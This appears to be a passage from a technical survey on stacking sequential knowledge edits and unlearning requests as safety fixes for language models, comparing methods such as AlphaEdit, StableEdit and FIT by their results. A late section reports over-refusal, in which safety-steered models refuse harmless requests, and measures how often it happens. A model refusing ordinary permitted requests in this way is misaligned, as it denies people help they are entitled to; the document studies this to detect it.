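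One likely reason is that the constraints don't stay fixed, because ROME and MEMIT search for each target on the current model. A damaged model may need a more extreme target to give the new answer, which would cause a larger weight change and more damage. No experiment here tests this feedback loop directly, but it fits the finding that stopping the search early delays the decline.

Another reason is that the rest of the network is not linear. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* suggests that an edited layer eventually drifts so far that later layers can't use its output. A steady change in the weights could then cause a sudden loss of ability. Projection theory doesn't rule this out, because general ability isn't one of the constraints, so a model could satisfy every edit exactly and still be useless.

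Safety edits made by fine-tuning may fail differently, because fine-tuning doesn't involve a separate search for a target output. In the early GPT-J experiments, fine-tuning with a strict limit on each weight change lost earlier edits much faster than ROME did, but it never caused a sudden collapse. However, *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* reports that 1,000 edits with aggressive LoRA settings reduced Mistral's MMLU score to 0.21, slightly below chance.

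## Choosing an editing method for a long sequence

Several newer methods keep a language model working after thousands of factual edits, and one has run to two million. Some prevent edits from changing the weights in certain directions, some control the size of each change, and others store it outside the main weights. However, the tests mostly use unrelated facts and report one average for the whole sequence, so they are weak evidence about a stack of related safety edits.

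### Keeping changes away from protected inputs

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a method that changes the weights only in directions that a chosen set of inputs doesn't use. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, set out the algorithm. The developer collects keys for knowledge that should stay the same, as the columns of K₀. The next step is to find the directions in which K₀K₀ᵀ has eigenvalues of almost zero, because the protected keys have almost no component along them. If the columns of U₀ are these directions, P = U₀U₀ᵀ projects any key onto them. PK₀ is then almost zero, so a weight change of the form ΔP hardly affects the protected outputs. For each batch, AlphaEdit picks the Δ that minimises

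‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and targets, and Kₚ contains the keys of all earlier edits. The three terms measure the error on the new edits, the disturbance to the earlier ones and the size of the change.

This kind of protection can remove the need for repeated passes. In the two-key example, if the developer fully protects edit 1's key, (1, 0), edit 2 can change only the second weight. Changing that weight by −0.8/0.6, or −1.33, brings edit 2's output from 0.8 to 0 and takes the model to the joint solution in one pass. The disadvantage is a larger change, 1.33 instead of the 0.8 needed without protection. If the keys were 10 degrees apart, the change would be 5.7 instead of 0.98.

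The changes get larger as the developer protects more inputs. The smallest change that closes a gap g for a key k has length ‖g‖/‖Pk‖, where P projects onto the unprotected directions. For a key in a random direction, protecting 90% of all directions makes the change about three times as long, and protecting 99% makes it ten times as long. Each row of an edited matrix in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 weights, so there are 14,336 independent directions. If each safety edit came with 1,000 prompts whose keys were independent, fully protecting 14 edits would use up 14,000 of them. Real prompts overlap, so the limit may be higher, but edits would become more disruptive well before reaching it.

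AlphaEdit doesn't run out of directions in this way, because it computes P once and protects earlier edits only with the softer penalty. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover those edits. Like ROME's weighting, it may also neglect inputs that are rare in the sample text, such as disguised requests for poison.

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the original results for 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100. The edits succeeded 99% of the time, but the model preferred the original answer for only 69% of neighbouring facts, down from 89%. In longer runs, performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of these purely factual edits also weakened the models' refusal behaviour.

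REVIVE, the method that Zhang and colleagues built to protect the dominant singular directions, works as a filter on any editor's output. It finds the smallest number m of dominant parts whose singular values add up to a chosen share of the total. It then removes everything in the update that reads from the first m input directions or writes to the first m output directions:

ΔW_safe = (I − UₘUₘᵀ) ΔW (I − VₘVₘᵀ).

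AlphaEdit computes the best change among the allowed ones, whereas REVIVE filters a change after it has been computed, so the result may miss its target. For a ROME update with C equal to the identity, if 60% of a key's squared length lies outside the protected input directions, the filtered update moves the output for that key at most 60% of the way to its target. The loss seems tolerable in practice, since MEMIT with REVIVE still reached 83% success on Llama 3 after 10,000 ZsRE edits. The longest test had 20,000 edits.

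DeltaEdit, which Cao and colleagues designed to reduce noise between edits, keeps each edit's change to the output nearly at right angles to earlier changes. Suppose an input wrongly activates 100 edits, each of which shifts the output by 0.01. The total shift is 1 if all the shifts point the same way, but only 0.1 if they are at right angles to one another. Each edited layer of Llama 3 8B outputs 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 changes can all be at right angles. DeltaEdit's test on this model stopped at 3,000 edits, below this limit.

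### Fixing the length of each target

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, tested the suspected feedback loop between damaged weights and extreme targets. If C is the identity, an exact edit replaces the part of W that acts on its key, so by Pythagoras

‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

In the two-key example, edit 2 replaces an output of 0.8 with 0, and the squared norm of the weights, ‖W‖², falls from 1 to 0.36. The norm grows only when the new value is longer than the old one. Liu and colleagues found that during MEMIT edits, the squared lengths of the old and new values both rose roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², but the new value's squared length rose faster. Each edit therefore adds an amount roughly proportional to the current ‖W‖², so the norm grows exponentially. The norms they measured in Llama 3 and GPT-J fit this pattern.

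Their remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), first runs about 1,000 trial edits on the original model to find a typical target length, τ. During the real sequence, it rescales each target to length τ without changing its direction. The matrix stops growing once the old values are, on average, as long as τ. The exact setting matters little, since varying τ from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the overall score after 4,000 edits by less than one point out of 100.

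The main runs combine NAS with AlphaEdit and make every edit separately, as a vendor does when it releases one fix at a time. They go through all 20,877 CounterFact edits and 19,086 ZsRE edits. The table shows the results without NAS and then with it:

| Model and dataset | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | Other facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 66% → 98% | 59% → 83% | 50% → 60% |
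| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 22% → 93% | 20% → 88% | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 63% → 99% | 55% → 91% | 55% → 61% |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 86% → 92% | 79% → 85% | 22% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | 85% → 90% | 58% → 55% | 69% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 97% → 97% | 86% → 88% | 40% → 43% |

Removing NAS ruins Llama 3 but makes little difference to Qwen2.5, so the feedback loop is not equally strong in every model. The loop is also not the only cause of collapse, since MEMIT with NAS still collapsed on Llama 3, though after 1,500 edits instead of 400. AlphaEdit with NAS lasted for the whole sequence, but the edited model preferred the original answer for only 60% of neighbouring CounterFact facts, compared with 90% before editing.

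NAS doesn't work by weakening each edit. When the researchers made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, 98% succeeded without NAS and 99% with it. NAS also made the order of edits matter less. The researchers sorted edits by the size of the weight change each needed on the original model. After 1,500 AlphaEdit edits without NAS, the overall score was 83 when the easiest edits came first and 55 when the hardest came first. With NAS, the scores were 85 and 88.

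### Normalising by running statistics

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that two editors known for surviving long sequences, UltraEdit and RLEdit, share a step that they call lifelong normalisation. UltraEdit doesn't search for a target value. For each example in a batch, it computes a gradient that shows how the edited layer's output should change to make the wanted answer more likely. It subtracts the average of all the gradients seen so far in the sequence and divides each entry by its standard deviation. It then finds the weight change Δ that minimises

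‖ΔH − V‖² + λ‖Δ‖²,

where H holds the keys and V holds the normalised gradients, multiplied by a learning rate and with their signs reversed. Each edit is therefore a step of standard size towards its constraint, and may stop short of it or overshoot.

Subtracting the average gradient removes the component that all the edits share, which would otherwise push the model the same way with every edit. Suppose two edits have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which point in almost the same direction. If the average over the sequence is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. In GPT-J, consecutive weight changes stayed nearly at right angles with normalisation but not without it.

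Ma and colleagues describe a self-sustaining loop. Controlled updates change the model slowly, so the running statistics remain accurate, which helps keep the next update under control. They prove that updates for unrelated edits become orthogonal on average as the sequence grows. The proof assumes that edits are drawn independently from one source and that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly. The orthogonality result does not cover related safety edits, and edits made in response to a run of similar incidents would violate the independence assumption.

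The study's most surprising result is that early edits can help later ones. The researchers applied the second half of a sequence of edits to both the unedited model and a model that already had the first half. These later edits worked better on the already edited model.

StableEdit, the researchers' improved version of UltraEdit, normally begins with at least 2,000 warm-up edits. When the researchers replaced these with 100 examples that updated the running statistics but left the weights alone, scores changed by only half a percentage point on average. Warm-up edits about medicine also worked almost as well as edits from the same dataset. The early edits therefore help mainly by providing these statistics, rather than by making later requirements easier to meet. A vendor could get most of the benefit from 100 examples without making any warm-up edits.

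Removing normalisation from StableEdit cut its success on Mistral 7B from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same as before any editing. Removing the warm-up or the full version of the rescaling lowered it by only two to four points. Ma and colleagues call the large drop a collapse, but unlike in the collapses described earlier, the weight changes had shrunk almost to nothing, leaving the model practically unedited. Normalisation divides the raw gradients by their standard deviation, which is about 0.01 or less, so it makes them at least 100 times larger. A higher learning rate might restore some of the lost success, so the drop alone doesn't show that normalisation prevents damage. The angles between updates are better evidence that it does.

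Normalisation isn't enough either. MEND also uses it, but after 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, almost none had held. Its second network doesn't adapt as the model changes.

StableEdit stayed stable over two million edits in batches of 100, and it takes about 0.1 seconds per edit, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit. Editing one fact at a time seems harder for this family of methods, which includes UltraEdit. UltraEdit's success on ZsRE was 90% after 20,000 edits in batches, but Liu and colleagues measured 78% after 19,086 edits made one at a time. Its success on CounterFact was only 60%.

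### Setting a budget for damage

LyapLock, from Wang and colleagues, adjusts the weight on old knowledge, which MEMIT keeps fixed, so that the average preservation loss stays within a budget D, which is a multiple of the loss after a single edit. With the paper's settings, the weight w starts at 1 and changes after each batch by the rule

w ← max(w + loss/D − 1, 1).

Each update minimises the squared error on the new edits and all earlier ones, plus w times the preservation loss. The weight w rises when the preservation loss after a batch is above the budget D, and falls only when the loss is below it. For example, if the loss is twice the budget after one batch, w rises to 2, and if the loss is 1.5 times the budget after the next, w rises to 2.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the average loss stays within the budget in the long run if w grows more slowly than the number of batches. In their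 tests, the loss stayed near the budget for 10,000 edits.

In the projection picture, the budget acts like one more constraint, which keeps the model within a certain distance of the original. If every solution that satisfies all the edits lies beyond that distance, the constraints can't all be met. The weight on old knowledge then keeps rising, and the edits have less and less effect. An urgent safety fix might then fail because earlier fixes had used up the budget.

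The results may also depend on the set-up. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, Wang and colleagues report 95% success, but Liu and colleagues measured 37% when they ran the method themselves.

### Storing edits outside the main weights

Storing edits externally avoids damage to the original weights but requires a rule for when an edit applies. *WISE* (2024) writes edits into a separate side memory and uses it only when an input's activation score exceeds a threshold recorded during editing. In tests with 1,000 ZsRE queries, almost all unrelated queries scored below 10, while edited questions and their paraphrases went to the side memory. One version merges all the edits into one side memory, where they can still interfere. Another keeps several side memories and must choose between them. *WISE* compares this second version with an "oracle" that always chooses correctly, which separates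 selection errors from errors in the stored edits.

GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, stores each edit with a key and applies it only to inputs whose activations are close enough to that key. *MEMOIR* (2025) writes each edit to a small part of an added memory, chosen according to the input, and retrieves the matching parts later. After 15,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, GRACE answered 99% of the edited questions correctly but only 28% of paraphrases. On the same two measures, MEMOIR scored 87% and 78%, and WISE scored 43% and 41%. All three left at least 98% of unrelated answers unchanged.

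A selection rule can be too narrow or too broad. When Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, GRACE succeeded on 99% of edited prompts but only 10% of paraphrases. The unedited model already preferred the new answer for 9% of paraphrases, so the edits had almost no effect on them. MEMOIR succeeded on 65% of paraphrases, but the share of neighbouring facts for which the model preferred the original answer fell from 90% to 55%.

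The conflict between edits therefore moves from the weights to the selection rule. In the two-key example, the painkiller questions have keys 0.63 apart. If each stored edit applies to every input within a set radius of its key, the two radii must add up to less than 0.63, or some inputs will match both edits. Smaller radii miss more paraphrases, including disguised requests from someone planning an overdose. If the two questions have the same wording, no radius can separate them.

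Safety edits may also need to act together. A question about a fact usually needs one stored answer, but a reply may have to meet requirements on toxicity, bias and privacy at once. A rule that selects a single edit would enforce only one of these requirements. Combining several edits could bring back the interference that storing them separately was meant to avoid.

### Comparing the longest tests

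The table compares long runs on versions of Llama 3. A dash means that the results don't include that figure.

| Method | Edits | Edit success (paraphrases) | Success on early edits alone | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 20,877 single edits, CounterFact | 66% (59%) | – | Near zero |
| AlphaEdit with NAS | 20,877 single edits, CounterFact | 98% (83%) | – | Mostly stable |
| StableEdit | 500,000 in batches, WikiBigEdit | 72% (67%) | – | Close to original after 30,000 |
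| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 in batches, CounterFact | 96% (–) | – | Mostly preserved |
| LyapLock | 10,000 in batches, CounterFact | 95% (82%) | – | Stable, even after 20,000 |
| DeltaEdit | 3,000, CounterFact | 94% (–) | – | Close to original |
| GRACE | 15,000, ZsRE | 99% (28%) | – | – |
| WISE | 15,000, ZsRE | 43% (41%) | – | – |
| MEMOIR | 15,000, ZsRE | 87% (78%) | – | – |

The rows aren't directly comparable. On ZsRE and WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, and in the DeltaEdit result on CounterFact, an edit succeeds only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. In the other CounterFact results, the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one. Even results for a single method vary widely. For ZsRE edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's success rate was 2% after 7,000 edits in the *MEMOIR* tests. Liu and colleagues measured 22% after 19,086 single edits,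 and Ma and colleagues measured 86% after 20,000 edits in batches, but 0% on Mistral 7B.

For a vendor that releases edits one at a time, AlphaEdit with NAS has the strongest results here. StableEdit suits large batches and needs much less compute. External storage makes sense when an edit must be easy to remove and covers a narrow set of inputs. These recommendations are inferred from results on factual edits, and a vendor would need to repeat the comparison on its own model.

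### Whether the scaling problem is solved

A model can keep most of its general ability through tens of thousands of factual edits, but a method that works for one run may fail in a longer one. Gupta and colleagues' method, which stops the target search early and penalises weight growth, performed well for 10,000 edits in their tests. When Liu and colleagues applied edits from WikiBigEdit one at a time, the method collapsed at around 25,000 edits, and its success rate was 5% after 32,541. Adding NAS raised that rate to 77%.

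A high average can also hide the loss of early edits. If 98% of 20,877 edits succeed, about 430 fail. If all the failures were among the first 1,000 edits, only 57% of those would still hold. With StableEdit, 28% of 500,000 edits fail, which is enough to include all of the first 100,000. Nothing suggests that failures are this concentrated, but an average can't rule it out. A vendor's earliest safety edits may be among its most important, so the vendor would need separate scores for them.

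The number of edits is also a poor measure of how many exact constraints a model can satisfy. Two million edits with generic keys and targets couldn't all hold exactly in matrices with 14,336 weights per row. The tests only require the right answer to score highest, which allows more edits to succeed, but many still fail. A safety requirement with a wide margin would allow fewer to succeed.

The most important untested case may be a sequence of conflicting edits. The edits in CounterFact and ZsRE mostly change facts about different subjects. Liu and colleagues varied the order of the edits, and Ma and colleagues switched abruptly between datasets. In the second test, StableEdit's success on the 400 edits after the switch was 89%, compared with 93% in a run without one. Neither test requires different answers to nearly identical inputs, as the two painkiller edits do. For such pairs, full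 protection requires large weight changes, a budget may block the later edit, and external storage needs a very precise selection rule. If the requirements contradict each other, none of these methods can satisfy both.

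## What happens when safety edits and unlearning requests are stacked

In the most direct test of stacked safety edits, a second edit undid part of the first. Tests of repeated unlearning run much longer, and most of the methods tested damage knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Theorems show that errors don't have to build up this way in convex models, but language models are not convex.

### A toxicity patch and a bias patch on one model

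Arif and colleagues combined two safety patches on Llama 2 7B, one against toxic language and one against gender bias. Each patch is a prefix of 50 trained vectors. They tested every combination on 120 prompts that tend to draw toxic text and 144 prompts about people at work, with 25 replies to each prompt.

They combined the patches in three ways. Averaging takes the mean of two separately trained patches. Stacking freezes the toxicity patch, trains a bias patch alongside it and puts both in front of every input. Sequential training continues from the finished toxicity patch, training the same 50 vectors on bias. In some runs they also mixed toxicity examples into the bias training, which they call replay.

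Lower is better in every column of the table. One bias score measures openly gendered wording, and the other measures bias in the model's next-word probabilities. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so high values usually mean less fluent writing.

| Patches | Toxic rate | Bias in wording | Bias in probabilities | Perplexity, toxicity prompts | Perplexity, bias prompts |
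|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Bias only | 0% | 0.01 | 0.49 | 13.2 | 7.1 |
| Averaged | 100% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 14.3 | 16.1 |
| Stacked, with replay | 83% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| Sequential, with replay | 58% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| Sequential, no replay | 58% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 15.5 | 10.0 |

The toxicity patch alone lowered the toxic rate by 57 percentage points. Sequential training reversed 15 points of that reduction, and stacking reversed 40. Replay, which was meant to protect the first edit, did not change the toxic rate in sequential training, but it improved the bias scores and made replies to the toxicity prompts more fluent.

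The bias patch had the lowest toxic rate, zero, but it also damaged the text. Perplexity on the toxicity prompts rose from 10.0 to 13.2, and a score for unusually varied wording rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Arif and colleagues therefore warn against treating the zero as an improvement. A toxicity test only checks for toxic content, so incoherent text can pass it. The same problem may affect the sequential results, where the variety score was about 0.17, compared with 0.02 for the toxicity patch alone. If some of those replies passed only because they were garbled, the second edit did more harm than the toxic rate shows.

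Arif and colleagues conclude that simply concatenating patches combines their effects, but their table doesn't support this. Stacking, the only method in the table that concatenates patches, left a toxic rate of 83%, even though the bias patch had the advantage of being trained with the toxicity patch already in front of the input. They report no result for two patches trained separately and then joined, which is what a vendor would probably want to ship.

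Freezing an edit's parameters doesn't protect its effect. With stacking, the toxicity patch's parameters stayed the same, but the toxic rate nearly doubled. A constraint usually depends on all the parameters together. For example, if an edit requires y = x, a later edit can break that constraint by changing y, even if x is frozen.

Each patch alone had a toxic rate of 43% or less, but the average of the two had a rate of 100%. This is evidence that the constraint sets are not convex. If the prefixes with a toxic rate of 43% or less formed a convex set, the average of the two patches would also be in that set.

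This experiment was small, used one model, and always applied the toxicity edit first. The 15-point loss is 18 of the 120 prompts, so its exact size is uncertain. The two bias scores match in each of the last three rows even though they measure different things, which may point to a reporting error.

### Repeated unlearning requests

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tests a model on four successive requests to forget groups of news articles. The basic method, SimNPO, makes the targeted text less likely while continuing to train the model on text it should keep. Between the first and fourth requests, the model's score on the news it was meant to keep fell 37.1%, from 0.475 to 0.298.

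Tang and Khanna then added a term that pushes the model's internal representations of the targeted text away from those of the retained text. With this term, the score fell by only 3.0%, from 0.423 to 0.410. Both percentages exclude the damage from the first request, which was larger with the new term. The final 0.410 is about 14% below SimNPO's score of 0.475 after one request.

The new term also weakened forgetting as the sequence went on. With the term, the forget score fell from 0.84 to 0.60, where 1 means the model has forgotten as much as one retrained without the articles. With SimNPO alone, the score rose from 0.56 to 1. After four requests, a combined score for forgetting and retention was nearly the same for both methods, at 0.49 with the term and 0.46 without it.

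A weaker setting of the same term kept more knowledge after the first request, scoring 0.473 compared with 0.423 for the stronger setting. A vendor that chose its settings by testing a single request would therefore have picked the weaker one. By the third request, the weaker setting's score had fallen to 0.103.

Some methods fail completely over longer sequences. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that gradient ascent on the targeted text rapidly degraded Llama 3 8B within 25 requests. They then tested ten methods on up to 300 requests, using a dataset of 600 synthetic texts split equally among personal information, copyrighted material and harmful content such as rumours.

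They compare each model with a reference model that never saw the texts to be forgotten. If F measures how well the edited model reproduces those texts and F₀ is the same measure for the reference, then

forget degree = max(0, 1 − |F/F₀ − 1|).

The score falls whether the model retains too much or too little. For example, if F₀ is 0.4, models with F = 0.6 and F = 0.2 both score 0.5. Retain utility is the corresponding score for the texts that the model should keep.

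| Method, on Llama 3 8B | Retain utility after 60 requests | Retain utility after 300 | Forget degree after 300 | MMLU after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 62.2% |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 58.4% |
| NPO with a penalty for changing other answers | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 61.2% |
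| FIT | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 65.6% |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler form of gradient ascent that weakens as the targeted text becomes less likely. FIT, the method Xu and colleagues propose, skips passages that repeat earlier requests, uses gentler training for text that affects the model more strongly, and changes only the quarter of the layers most relevant to each request. Of these three steps, the choice of training method matters most. Without that step, retain utility after 300 requests was 0.07 instead of 0.71.

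Even with FIT, retain utility fell by 0.17 between request 60 and request 300. The final MMLU score was within half a percentage point of the reference model's, so anyone checking only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

Damage can also shrink as requests accumulate. With gradient ascent plus a retain loss, retain utility was almost zero after 60 requests but 0.48 after 300. Each request included more training on retained text, which probably restored some of what the early requests had destroyed. Under plain gradient ascent, a larger model, Qwen3 14B, kept its retain utility for longer, with 0.68 after 60 requests, but was at zero by request 180.

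### Why forgetting twice can overshoot

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of damage. Each unlearning request reduces the model's general ability somewhat, and these losses add up. A request can also make the model partly forget material that a later request targets. Unlearning that material at full strength then removes too much, which Wuerkaixi and colleagues call cascading degradation.

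To test this, they used NPO with a retain loss to train a model to forget 20 fictional authors, in five successive requests of four authors each. Just before each request after the first, the model already gave the answers that request targeted a much lower probability than it had at the start.

They then unlearned each group separately, starting from the original model each time, and adjusted the training so that the model forgot each group about as thoroughly as in the sequence. The sequence did more damage per request, and the difference grew. When they instead unlearned all the groups requested so far in one joint run, again matching the amount of forgetting, general performance fell only mildly. A reasonable joint solution therefore seems to exist, and the damage comes largely from unlearning the groups one after another.

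The simplest case is a model with a single score s, which gives the targeted answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With a learning rate of 1, each step of gradient ascent changes the score by

s ← s − (1 − p).

When p is high, the steps are small. As p falls, they get larger. Suppose the vendor runs ten steps for every request and wants p to end below 0.4:

| Starting point | After ten steps | Distance moved |
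|---|---|---|
| s = 2, p = 0.88 | s = −0.46, p = 0.39 | 2.5 |
| s = 0, p = 0.5 | s = −8.6, p = 0.0002 | 8.6 |

Ten steps are just enough to unlearn an answer to which the model gives a high probability p. If an earlier request has already lowered p to 0.5, the same ten steps move the score more than three times as far. A projection would stop as soon as p reached 0.4, after moving the score only 0.41.

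Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a more general version for logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. If two datasets have the same labels and are closely enough correlated, unlearning the second with gradient ascent changes the model more when the first has already been unlearned. The extra change grows with the number of training steps.

With exact projections, an earlier edit with a similar key and the same target would make the second correction smaller. Gradient ascent has no target, and Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that in logistic regression its loss falls without limit. NPO's updates do weaken, but only relative to a reference model, so they return to full strength with each new request if the developer uses the current model as the reference.

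Consecutive unlearning requests did less harm when they were unrelated. When the researchers had a model forget news articles and then a Harry Potter book, the switch lowered general performance only slightly, and by less than removing one Harry Potter book after another. When they returned to news for the third request, most methods did much worse.

The unlearning method ALKN weakens the training on material the model has already partly forgotten. It trains a copy of the model to know the targeted text better, then subtracts most of the resulting change in weights from the original model. If the model gives a word probability p, ALKN multiplies that word's contribution to the training by 1/(1 + e^(−10(p−1))). This multiplier is 0.5 when p is 1, but only 0.007 when p is 0.5.

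The small model Phi-1.5 had a general performance score of 0.52 before unlearning. After the five requests, it scored 0.45 with ALKN and 0.18 with NPO and a retain loss. With ALKN but without the adjusted weights, it scored 0.34 and forgot more than it needed to. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, ALKN's retain utility still fell over longer sequences, from 0.80 after 60 requests to 0.62 after 300.

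A vendor can get some of the same benefit by testing the model before each request and stopping training once the answer is unlikely enough, which makes the requests behave more like projections.

### Error bounds for convex models

Errors need not accumulate if each update also corrects what earlier updates left behind. Suppose each deletion moves the correct model, the one that retraining would produce, by at most d. Suppose also that the update after each deletion leaves only a fraction q of the remaining distance. If eᵣ is the error after request r, then

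eᵣ ≤ q(eᵣ₋₁ + d).

Starting from zero, the error never exceeds qd/(1 − q), however many requests arrive. If q is 0.5, the limit is d.

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) use this kind of contraction in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*. After each deletion, they take a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the remaining data. They prove that the performance loss stays below a fixed limit for any number of requests. The noise makes the released model hard to distinguish from one that never had the deleted group in its training data but went through the same earlier deletions.

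Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, update the model after each deletion with Newton's method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account. They measure the error against a model retrained on the data left after all the deletions so far. One to three Newton steps per deletion keep this error within a set tolerance when the deletions make up any fixed share of the dataset. One step is enough if the developer keeps a private copy of the model without noise and certifies each release separately. Three are needed if the developer keeps only the published models and certifies the whole series of releases together.

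The proof relies on strong convexity, which means the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. The distance to the retrained model is therefore at most the length of the gradient divided by μ. The developer can use this bound to check the error after every deletion without retraining, and keep updating the model until the error is small enough. In a test with 1,200 examples and 300 parameters, noise from the previous release put the model about 3,300 times the tolerance from its target before the last of 300 deletions. The update reduced that distance to 0.03 times the tolerance.

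These guarantees hold only under assumptions much stronger than language models satisfy. Shang and colleagues assume a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution, fewer parameters than training examples, and an order of deletions fixed in advance. Benarroch and colleagues don't assume Gaussian inputs, but they also assume strong convexity and require the deletion requests to be independent of one another. Their guarantee covers each deleted group separately and doesn't extend to all the groups together. Both methods also need access to the remaining training data.

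Both papers assume that requests don't depend on earlier releases. Safety edits would break this assumption even if language models were convex. A vendor usually discovers a safety problem by watching how the current model behaves, so each edit depends on the results of earlier edits.

The theorems suggest replacing plain gradient ascent, which has no definite endpoint, with training that does. Both methods train towards the best fit to the remaining data, so a later update can correct an earlier one that went too far.

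### Refusals of harmless requests

Edits that make a model refuse dangerous requests are easy to satisfy together, because a model that refuses everything satisfies them all. These edits usually have a milder side effect called over-refusal, in which the model starts to refuse harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 cases in which one of eight models had given harmful help, and tested four steering methods on 50 cases from each of four models. For each case, they checked whether the steered model refused the original request and 19 harmful variants. They also checked whether it still answered ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five that reused its key words.

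AST steers the model towards refusal on every input, while CAST does so only when the activations match a certain pattern. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer adjust the steering strength. The table shows results for two of the models.

| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 31% | 97% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 88% | 74% | −2.5 |
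| Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer | 89% | 65% | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AST | 88% | 48% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 82% | 71% | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no steering | 18% | 99% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, AlphaSteer | 66% | 95% | −10.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, AdaSteer | 88% | 87% | −4.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, AST | 87% | 28% | −17.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 59% | 77% | −0.5 |

With CAST, Llama answered 26 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests, but its MMLU score hardly changed. With AlphaSteer, Gemma lost ten points on MMLU but still answered 95% of the harmless requests. A vendor therefore needs to test both MMLU performance and how often the model answers harmless requests.

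The cause of over-refusal also varied. With AlphaSteer, Llama mostly refused harmless requests that shared the structure of the dangerous one, and seldom refused those that shared only its words. A test based on alarming words alone would have missed most of these refusals.

These harmless requests were deliberately written to resemble dangerous ones, so over-refusal in ordinary use is probably much rarer. The automatic refusal classifier matched human judgments on 92.6% of a sample of replies. It missed more refusals than it wrongly reported, so the true share of harmless requests answered may be slightly lower than measured.

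Canesse and colleagues leave interference among many repairs to future work. Over-refusal could add up if several repairs affect the same harmless question. For example, if each of three repairs independently left a 71% chance of an answer, all three together would leave about 36%. Over-refusal from repairs on different subjects might not add up this way, but each repair could cause over-refusal in its own area.

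A vendor can require each refusal edit to preserve the model's answers to similar but harmless prompts. The edit then has to make the model respond differently to similar prompts, which is as hard as reconciling the two painkiller edits.

### The longest stacks tested

Xu and colleagues tested the longest sequence in these experiments, 300 unlearning requests, and note that earlier studies of language models typically used fewer than ten. Only about a third of their dataset is harmful content, and every request is for the same kind of change, forgetting a text. The test therefore provides little evidence about stacks that combine requirements on toxicity, bias, privacy and dangerous advice.

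The experiment by Arif and colleagues added two different safety requirements one after another, the most of any experiment covered here. Longer stacks may exist, especially inside AI companies.

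## Testing a stack for hidden conflict

Published experiments cover so few stacked safety edits that a vendor has to test its own stack. It needs a test set for each edit and should rerun every test set after each batch of edits. It should also run three checks on spare copies of the model: repeat the edits and record the size of each correction, apply a sample of the edits in a different order, and train one copy on all the constraints together for comparison. The evidence for these steps comes mostly from factual edits.

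### Writing a test set for each edit

The vendor should write the tests for each edit before making it and run them on the unedited model too, or it won't know whether a later failure is new. Each test set needs the prompts that led to the edit, rephrasings of them, and harmless prompts that resemble them.

The way a test scores replies can greatly change the result. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used six editing methods to correct ordinary questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, and applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Edits succeed about 96% of the time in the usual tests, but only 38.5% of these edits worked when the model answered as it would in everyday use.

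The usual tests repeat the exact prompt used for the edit. As the model answers, they feed it the correct answer up to that point (teacher forcing). They also cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer and give credit for partial matches. The table shows how Llama 3 8B's success on 3,000 questions fell as the tests became more realistic. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

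| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary test | 100% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| Put instructions before the question | 94% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
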